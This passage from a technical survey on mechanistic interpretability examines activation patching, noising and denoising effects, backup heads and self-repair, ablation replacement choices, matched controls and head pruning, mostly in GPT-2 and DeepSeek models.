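A patching effect measures how the model's output changes when one component changes and the rest of the model runs as usual. It can be close to zero for a component that contributes a lot to the output, if another component can make the same contribution. It can also be large for a component that contributes only in combination with others.

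### Two toy circuits

Suppose two circuits each have two components, A and B, and output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the reference prompt. The backup circuit outputs 1 if at least one of A and B has its clean activation, and the joint circuit outputs 1 only if both do. Here, a noising effect is the drop in the output and a denoising effect is the rise, so a positive effect always means that the component helps produce the clean output.

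| | Backup circuit | Joint circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A | 0 | 1 |
| Noising A and B together | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 |
| Subset sampling estimate for A | p | 1 − p |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The results for B are the same. In the backup circuit, the two noising effects add up to 0, although patching both components removes the whole behaviour. In the joint circuit, they add up to 2, twice the size of the whole behaviour.

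Subset sampling compares runs that patch A with runs that don't. In the backup circuit, patching A removes the output only in runs that also patch B, which happens with probability p, so A scores p. In the joint circuit, patching A always removes the output, but runs that don't patch A also lose it with probability p, so A scores 1 − p. Under the Shapley value, A gets the credit when it is removed second in the backup circuit or first in the joint circuit. Each order occurs half the time, so A scores 1/2 in both circuits.

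For a researcher who wants the effect of patching A alone, the score of p in the backup circuit is all bias, because the correct value is 0. But the bias also shows that A is a backup, which the noising effect does not. The bias is easy to miss at p = 0.01, so it helps to run subset sampling at two values of p. A component's score rises with p if it matters more when others are missing, and falls if it relies on them. The Shapley value can't distinguish the two circuits. In a real model, the change in the score reflects the sum of all of a component's interactions, so a backup relation with one component can cancel a dependence on another.

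### The interaction term

Noising and denoising give opposite answers in both toy circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the gap between them as an interaction term, which takes four runs for each prompt pair. Let Y(clean, ref) be the output measure when the component has its reference activation and everything else in the residual stream at that point comes from the clean prompt. The other three combinations follow the same pattern. Then

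noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, ref),

denoising effect = Y(ref, clean) − Y(ref, ref),

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, ref) − Y(ref, clean) + Y(ref, ref),

and so

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

In causal mediation analysis, the noising effect is the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect. The interaction is −1 in the backup circuit and +1 in the joint circuit. In a less extreme case, the logit difference might be 3.4 in the clean run, 0.2 in the reference run, 2.8 in the noised run and 1.0 in the denoised run. The noising effect is then 3.4 − 2.8 = 0.6 and the denoising effect is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the interaction is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

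The identity is simple arithmetic, and it would hold for any four numbers. The useful result is a limit on how large the interaction can be:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything else in the residual stream at that point. K is the largest curvature of the output measure in the region between the four runs, where curvature is the rate at which a slope changes.

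For example, suppose the later layers multiply the component's output m by another value b. On the reference prompt both are 0, and on the clean prompt m is 2 and b is 3. The output is 6 when both have their clean values and 0 for the other three combinations of these values, so the interaction is 6. The bound is also 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Halving the changes in m and b reduces the interaction to 1.5. If the later layers add m and b instead, the curvature and the interaction are both zero, however different the prompts are. Transformers do many multiplications like this, since an attention head multiplies weights that depend on some components by values that depend on others.

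The bound does not determine how strong the curvature is in a real model. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives a formula for an upper limit on how much an attention block's output can respond when one key or value token changes. The limit held at all twelve places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But Khemais hasn't chained these limits across several layers, so they don't yet bound the interaction for a component far from the output.

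### How much the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured noising and denoising effects for every attention head, using exact patching, and compared the two rankings.

| Task | Reference prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
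| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Greater-than | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree when the prompts are very similar, as the bound predicts. When six heads' activations were moved gradually from the clean value to the reference value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The lowest correlations also cover the many heads with almost no effect, so a value of 0.15 doesn't mean that the rankings of the important heads are almost unrelated.

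Test models can make the problem look smaller than it is. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use its models to test circuit-finding methods because they know the right circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction was zero for every component and prompt pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when one operation combines a component's output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. A method that does well on these models has therefore hardly been tested on the interactions found in trained ones.

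### Which heads each direction misses

In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could compare the scores with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit. The table gives average scores over 1,000 prompt pairs, where the reference prompts name three unrelated people. The number in brackets is the head's rank among all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
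|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup for the copying heads | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Suppresses the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
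| Layer 10, head 7 | Works against the right name | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising badly underrates the heads that copy the right name. Head 6 in layer 9 looks harmful under noising, because patching it raises the logit difference. The four backup heads that behave most like the copying heads rank 4–12 under denoising but 15–128 under noising.

Ranking heads by their denoising effects removes the interaction but hides other heads. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high, at 19. These heads contribute through later heads that need several signals at once, so restoring one of the nine does little while the rest of the model is processing a sentence in which no name occurs twice.

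Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. When the reference prompt swaps the two names, the interactions almost disappear and the rankings nearly match. But both prompts then repeat a name in the same place, and four of the heads that detect this repetition fall outside the top 26 under noising. The two directions agree partly because this prompt pair no longer tests those heads.

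### When several components change together

A circuit test patches many components at once, which adds interactions among them. For two components, the cross-interaction is the effect of noising both together minus the sum of the effects of noising each alone. It is +1 in the backup circuit and −1 in the joint circuit. The interaction term has the opposite signs because it starts from the reference run, while the cross-interaction starts from the clean run.

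Head 6 in layer 8 uses information from head 5 in layer 5. Their noising effects are 1.214 and 1.082, and their cross-interaction is −0.503, so patching both lowers the logit difference by about 1.79, less than the sum of 2.30, because each head's score counts part of the path they share. The opposite happens with two feed-forward blocks in the greater-than task. Ablating the block in layer 1 lowers the output measure by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. The blocks' functions overlap, so each partly compensates when only the other is ablated.

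Sets of three or more components can have interactions that don't show up in any pair. A circuit of 26 heads contains 325 pairs and about 67 million sets of two or more heads, so measuring every interaction isn't feasible even in GPT-2 small.

Patching all 26 heads in the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Patching every head did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. This happens because the effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact, so no single number can describe how much they matter. While the circuit is intact, these heads help, and patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is patched, they push the output towards the wrong name, and patching them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

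### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three copying heads (the name movers) to check whether they had missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started contributing directly to the right name. Wang and colleagues chose the eight with the largest direct effects after the knockout and named them Backup Name Mover Heads.

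Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the copying heads and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The eight heads don't all work as backups in the same sense. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each one with and without the three copying heads in place. Three of the four that most resemble copying heads had about the same effect either way, although their interaction terms are negative like those in the toy backup circuit. Head 2 in layer 10 did act as a backup, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the copying heads were removed. Head 2 in layer 11 went from −0.36 to 0.24, so it normally hurts the task but helps when the copying heads are missing.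 A negative interaction term shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, but not which other head is responsible.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so could encourage it to develop backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct contribution of attention layer 20. Ablating most layers also did less damage than losing their direct contribution alone. The researchers had expected it to do at least as much, because later layers would also lose the ablated layer's input.

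Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct logit. An average over many prompts can therefore show moderate compensation even when no individual prompt does.

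Possibly 30% of this compensation comes from the normalisation step before the logits and requires no change in any other component. Removing a head's output often makes the final residual vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and the rescaling factor is 1.02. Removing the head then gives a logit of 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% rescaling offsets almost two fifths of the head's lost contribution.

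### Do backups switch on?

Some compensation comes from components that were already active before the knockout, rather than from backups that become active only when another component fails. Head 7 in layer 10, for example, lowers the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. When the copying heads are knocked out, head 7 has less to suppress, so it does less harm to the right name's logit and the output partly recovers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after this knockout to head 7 and the other head that lowers the right name's logit. It also finds that the backup heads use a different mechanism.

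Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was already present. They gradually changed the activations of one or two key neurons between their values on a true statement and on a matched false one, and measured how much each later unit contributed to the model's verdict. They describe the contribution as

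contribution = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 at the clean activation, 0 halfway and −1 at the other statement's activation. If a unit has an own value of −0.1 and a γ of −0.4, it contributes −0.5 in the normal run and −0.1 at the halfway point. Weakening the signal has raised the output by 0.4, although nothing has switched on.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later units had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten circuit heads in the layers after the patched copying heads followed the formula, and all seven opposed the signal. The slope was −0.89 for head 7 in layer 10, but no steeper than −0.13 for any of the backup heads.

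The straight lines predicted the results at two held-out values of λ fairly well, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. However, those values lay between the ones used to fit the lines, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements was more accurate. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of prompts, so they could change smoothly even if a backup switched on at a different value of λ on each prompt. The case that the opposition is always present is convincing for heads that visibly work against the right answer in normal runs, but less so for the backup heads.

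Later layers can also counteract earlier ones when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to partly reverse the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers altered a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Ablating a layer in these models therefore removes both its contribution and part of the correction, so the measured effect is smaller than the contribution. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so results from its indirect object circuit may understate how common compensation is in newer models.

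### Finding components that matter only after a failure

Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head, so no score computed from these quantities can distinguish the two. Attribution patching can therefore miss a dormant backup, as noising does, even when its gradients are perfectly accurate.

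Their alternative is to choose a group of important heads, remove it, and measure how much the effect of ablating every other head grows:

score(u) = size of u's effect with the group removed − size of u's effect with the group present.

With the three copying heads removed as a group, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best score from the intact model, a version of AtP*, reached 66.5%. Other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

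The 94.1% figure is not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues had defined the backup heads by their effects after the same knockout. In a second test that avoids this problem, Gong and colleagues removed the copying heads and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that those eight couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. In tests on other groups of heads, the scores agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

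This method requires a researcher to know which group to remove. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, instead find one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as parts of an AND gate, like the joint toy circuit, and those found only by denoising as parts of an OR gate, like the backup one. They classify connections found by both as additive, meaning that their effects add. The two searches have to be equally strict, because if one keeps more connections than the other, some additive connections will appear in only one circuit and be misclassified. The three classes also can't describe a head that changes from harmful to helpful, like head 2 in layer 11.

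### When a single-component score is enough

A noising effect correctly measures what happens when one component alone takes its reference activation, even if components interact. Interactions matter when a researcher treats the effect as the component's own contribution, or uses it to predict what will happen when several components change.

Measuring each head's effect by both noising and denoising is a useful first check that takes little compute. In GPT-2 small, it requires 288 patched runs per prompt pair instead of 144. If a head's two effects are close, its effect depends little on whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the reference prompt. The check covers only the difference between those two prompts, so the reference prompt must still change the information that the behaviour depends on.

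Passing this check doesn't rule out a backup. The noising and denoising effects of head 2 in layer 11 are nearly equal, at −0.359 and −0.361, yet its effect changes sign once the copying heads are removed. Before using single scores to choose a set of components, a researcher should also patch the whole set and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects. A large gap proves that the components interact, but a small gap is weaker evidence that they don't, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. A small gap also doesn't show whether there are backups outside the set. The researcher can look for those by removing the set and scoring the remaining heads again, which takes at most another 144 runs per prompt pair.

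## How do the experimenter's choices change the ranking?

Two researchers can run the same model on the same prompts and still rank its components differently, because they can differ in what they replace a component's activation with, where in the program they make the replacement, and which part of the output they score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two used the same method.

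### What each replacement removes

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including the part that is the same on every prompt, which mean ablation keeps. Both can give a component a value it never takes in normal operation. Resample ablation always uses a real activation, but from a different prompt, so later components may receive contradictory information.

In this invented example, components A and B each have two equally likely activations. The model's output equals A's activation in one case and the square of B's activation in the other. The table gives the average squared change in the output.

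| Replacement | A, with activation 4 or 6 | B, with activation −2 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 16 |
| Mean | 1 | 16 |
| Resampled | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

B's square is always 4, so whether B is −2 or 2 doesn't affect the output. But zero and mean ablation both set B to 0, a value it never takes in a normal run, and the output drops to 0. As a result, mean ablation ranks B far above A, while the other three replacements rank A first.

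The last row uses a method from *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, in which Li and Janson ask how well the model could do without the information that a component carries about the current input. Optimal ablation sets the activation to whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))].

M(X) is the model's normal output on a random input X, M_A(X, a) is its output with the activation of component A fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. The component's score is the average loss at a*, the constant that makes this average smallest. In the example, a* is 5 for A and either 2 or −2 for B. Real networks have no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

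Replacing an activation with the constant that minimizes average loss gives the lowest score of any replacement that ignores the current input. Let g(a) be the average loss with the activation fixed at a. Zero ablation scores g(0), mean ablation scores g at the average activation, and resample ablation scores the average of g over the activations it draws. None of these can be below the minimum of g. Li and Janson attribute the excess over this minimum to "spoofing", the harm a replacement does by passing misleading information to later components, rather than to the harm from deleting information.

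Optimal ablation still keeps anything that is constant across the inputs, so the constant neuron from the earlier toy model would score zero, as it does under mean ablation.

### How optimal ablation performs

Li and Janson scored the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task under each replacement, then compared the resulting rankings with the one from matched reference prompts. The last column gives the median component's score under optimal ablation as a share of its score under each replacement.

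| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Optimal score as a share of this score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over matched prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

By Li and Janson's definition, most of the damage from zero, mean and resample ablation is therefore spoofing. This affects the size of the scores more than the ranking, since mean and resample ablation still rank the components much as matched prompts do, although zero ablation's ranking differs more. Optimal ablation's high correlation with matched prompts is evidence in its favour only to the extent that matched prompts give the right ranking, and they miss components that respond to both prompts in the same way. The main practical advantage of optimal ablation is that it works on tasks where nobody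 can construct a good reference prompt.

Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. With 1,000 connections left intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under matched prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. But gradient descent tuned the constants that replace the ablated components while it was selecting the circuit. Those constants can themselves lower the loss, for example by pushing the output towards names in general, so the low loss can't be attributed to the circuit alone.

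Li and Janson also applied optimal ablation to causal tracing, a form of denoising that researchers use to find where a model recalls a fact. They corrupt the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", usually with random noise, then restore some of the original activations and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 20.2% of the probability after noise and 42.6% after optimal ablation of the subject. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% after noise and 1.7% after optimal ablation. Optimal ablation therefore gives a much sharper contrast between layers, but nobody knows which result is right because the true location of the recall is unknown.

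### The same circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit reproduced 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they mean-ablated every head outside it. When Miller and colleagues retested the circuit in 2024, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the test also distinguished between token positions. Computing each mean over more sentences also raised the scores.

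Some of these differences arise because the ablation methods test different things. Miller and colleagues examined a small compiled transformer that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation removes them and makes it look essential. Earlier researchers had graded three resampling-based search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adjusted the algorithms to score connections and graded them against the resampling circuit, all three were perfect.

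Later studies suggest that the choice between zero and mean ablation often matters less in newer models. The clearest case is *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which ablated the 1% of units that responded most to each grammatical rule it tested. The accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the first five, the units' average activations were very close to zero, so the two ablations were almost the same intervention. Much of the literature on replacement values uses GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero, so it may exaggerate the difference between zero and mean ablation for other models.

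Li and Subramani likewise found that the accuracy drops from zero ablation and mean ablation were strongly correlated in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The correlation was 0.97 for circuits of heads and blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. They had already chosen the circuits by other means, so these correlations compare the effects of removing a given circuit and don't show whether the two ablations would select the same one.

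The scoring method made a much larger difference in the same experiments. Component scores from integrated gradients and relevance patching had an average rank correlation of 0.36 on the same prompt. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from the direction of the patch, since Li and Subramani computed the relevance coefficients on the reference prompt, which corresponds to denoising.

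The top of a ranking can also be more robust than the rest. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and found that the first feed-forward block ranked highest for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping activations between prompts. The backup heads in the indirect object task are harder to find. When Gong and colleagues ablated heads one at a time, a random backup head outranked a random other head 60% of the time with zero ablation, 69% with resampling and 75% with the mean. Removing the main heads first, as they propose, helped more than changing the replacement, raising the figure to between 94% and 97% with every replacement they tried.

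Zero ablation can also make an unimportant set of heads look sufficient. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 70% of its accuracy when all heads outside a comparison set were set to zero, but zeroing only the comparison set lowered accuracy by less than 6%. The model may have kept 70% because its heads are redundant, or because some of the zeroed heads interfere with the task.

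### Ablating the wrong numbers

A program can also make the replacement in the wrong place. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer computes 64 numbers. The attention block joins them into one vector of 768 numbers, then multiplies it by an output matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. To ablate one head, a program must zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication. Zeroing 64 numbers of the block's final output instead removes part of every head's contribution.

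Suppose a block has two heads, which output 2 and 1, and its matrix writes their sum to the first coordinate and their difference to the second. The block returns (3, 1). Without the first head, it would return (1, −1). Zeroing the first coordinate of (3, 1) gives (0, 1), which still includes contributions from both heads.

Huang found this mistake in an existing program and measured its effect on a copying task, in which GPT-2 small sees four words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the faulty scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two rankings had none of their top five heads in common. Two random sets of five heads would also share none about 84% of the time, so the faulty ranking was about as useful as a random one. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five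 heads again didn't overlap.

The mistake is easy to make because the faulty program runs normally and produces plausible numbers. Huang doesn't estimate how many published results it affects. A short test can rule it out by checking that the intervention zeroes exactly one head's numbers before the mixing step and leaves the other heads' unchanged.

### When accuracy stops moving

Accuracy measures only whether the model's top choice is right, so it can miss large changes in confidence. GPT-2 small was right on 99.5% of Huang's copying examples, but the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, or a probability of about 0.44. If removing a head lowers the log-probability by 0.41, the probability falls to about 0.29. If no other word has a probability above 0.2, the model still picks the right one and accuracy doesn't change.

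At the other extreme, the model got none of Huang's addition problems right. No ablation could lower that score, but the log-probability of the right answer, −7.44 on average, could still fall. Huang therefore ranked the heads by log-probability. DistilGPT2 also got no addition problems right, but it scored only 90% on copying, where accuracy had more room to change.

### Matched controls

Removing almost any component of a network does some damage, so a drop in performance means little until a researcher knows how much damage removing a comparable set would do. Huang chose the five heads that scored highest on 100 copying examples and measured them on another 100. He compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers.

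| Heads ablated, GPT-2 small | Average drop in log-probability | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets matched the selected heads. Each figure is an average over five heads that Huang ablated one at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing them together.

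The effect may not be specific to copying. Ablating the same heads also lowered the log-probability of correct sums, by about 0.27 on average, leaving a difference of 0.139 between the tasks. Compared with the differences produced by ablating random sets of heads, this gave a p-value of 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result regardless. The difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. But in DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492, with p = 0.001.

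Four of the five heads in GPT-2 are in the first two layers, where a head can easily affect every task. But addition is an odd comparison, because the model can't do it. A task that the model performs well would better test whether the heads do anything special for copying.

Studies without such controls are hard to interpret. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for heads that join a model's circuits when developers train it to reason. They zeroed between five and ten of these heads in two DeepSeek models and compared the results with the results of zeroing heads from the original model's circuits or from circuits for trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved in two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC.

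| Heads set to zero | AIME, 1.5B model | AMC, 1.5B model | AIME, 7B model | AMC, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Original model's heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues interpret the drops in the smaller model as evidence that the new heads support reasoning. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem, and ablating the trivia heads did far more harm. In the larger model, all three ablations raised the AIME score. Ablating many random sets of heads would show how much of this is noise.

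A control also needs to be similar to the selected set. Li and Subramani match theirs by number and type, so the control for a circuit with 14 feed-forward blocks and three heads has the same number of each. Without this matching, the comparison might only show that removing a block does more damage than removing a head. The difference between the selected set and the control can be small even when the selected set matters. In the study of grammatical rules, mean-ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units.

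### Which tokens to score

Models that reason in writing produce hundreds of tokens before they answer, so a researcher has to choose which tokens the output measure covers. The final answer seems a natural choice. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this choice on two DeepSeek models trained to reason and two ordinary Qwen models of the same sizes, using school mathematics problems.

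Mishra scored each head by replacing its output with its mean and measuring how much the loss rose, either on the answer tokens or on the reasoning tokens. He then pruned the lowest-scoring heads under each ranking and tested the model on at least 500 new problems. Under both rankings, he pruned the number of heads at which pruning by the reasoning-token scores halved the model's accuracy. For each repetition, or seed, he computed the scores on a new sample of 128 correctly solved problems.

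| Model | Heads pruned | Accuracy lost by scoring answers instead of reasoning (points) | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Qwen, 7B | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

In the smaller models, the loss was positive for every seed. Pruning by answer tokens left them with close to zero accuracy, and they answered in a recognisable format only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with over 97% after pruning by reasoning tokens. The results for the larger models are inconclusive. The three seeds for the 7B DeepSeek model gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, so the average of −1.1 isn't evidence that the choice of tokens stops mattering at that size.

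Mishra's explanation is that the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning, so the final answer is a copy. In the smaller DeepSeek model, the answer tokens had an average loss of 0.00065, equivalent to a probability of 99.9%. Few ablations can change that probability, and one head accounted for 97% of the total importance. The order of the other 335 heads was close to arbitrary.

A control experiment suggests that this is only part of the reason. Mishra also scored the answer tokens with the reasoning deleted from the prompt, which raised their loss by 1.24 to 1.65 in the four models. These scores were no longer saturated, but the smaller models still lost 27.6 and 35.9 points when pruned by them, at least as much as before. A head's effect on the answer may be a poor guide to whether the model needs that head to write out the reasoning.

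Before running the test, Mishra predicted that models whose answer scores were concentrated in one head would lose the most accuracy. The results didn't support this. The model with the most concentrated scores lost the least accuracy, and the one with the least concentrated scores lost the most. But with only four models, two of which gave very noisy results, the test can't establish a relation in either direction.

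He also recommends judging pruned models by accuracy instead of perplexity because the two can disagree, but the evidence for this is weak. In the smaller DeepSeek model, pruning by answer tokens raised the loss on reasoning text by 3.18 more than pruning by reasoning tokens did, so perplexity clearly reflected the damage. The two measures disagreed only in the 7B Qwen model, whose accuracy result is one of the unresolved ones.

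### How small can a component be?

Mishra also tested whether neuron scores replicate. The smaller DeepSeek model has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward blocks. He ablated groups of different sizes, scored them on two separate halves of the sample and compared the rankings.

| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

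The correlation stayed above 0.8 for groups of more than 100 neurons. Removing one neuron typically had an effect of 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that Mishra estimated as the smallest change he could distinguish from rounding error. Single-neuron rankings were therefore noise, and about 100 neurons was the smallest group with reproducible scores.

This threshold comes from one model, one task and an output measure that averages over long passages of reasoning. Kramár and colleagues found individual neurons that clearly affect the next token after short prompts. A neuron can have a large effect on one word of a long solution but a negligible average effect across the whole solution.

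Mishra argues that the effects of single neurons cancel. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, while the sum of the members' separate effects was negative in all 50. The sum was typically about ten times the size of the group's effect. Interactions between neurons could produce this, as could measurement error. Each single effect is smaller than the rounding error. If Mishra subtracted the same baseline loss every time, a small error in that baseline would also shift all the effects in the same direction, and adding 100 of them would multiply the error by 100.

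Heads are large enough to measure individually, but a few controls may not be enough to interpret the result. In a preliminary test, removing the top-ranked head of the 7B DeepSeek model lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%. Of three random heads from the early layers, two made almost no difference when removed, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test.

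He also tried to find the components that matter specifically for reasoning, by subtracting each component's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning text. For heads, the resulting ranking differed from the ordinary one no more than it differed between two halves of the data. For neurons, removing the top 1% by ordinary importance raised the loss on reasoning by 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the top 1% by reasoning-specific importance. The ordinary scores are therefore the better choice for pruning a model while protecting its reasoning.

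### From importance to pruning and editing

Pruning resembles the experiment that produces the scores, since both remove components. Mishra's head rankings were useful for pruning when he scored reasoning tokens. The smaller DeepSeek model kept about half its accuracy after he removed 40 heads using these rankings, compared with 1.2% when he chose the heads by the size of their weights. Editing differs from the scoring experiment because it changes a component so that the model gives a new answer.

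Several editing methods used causal tracing to choose which layers to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing effect predicts where edits succeed, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used an editing method called ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success. Adding the tracing effect as a second predictor raised this to 94.8%.

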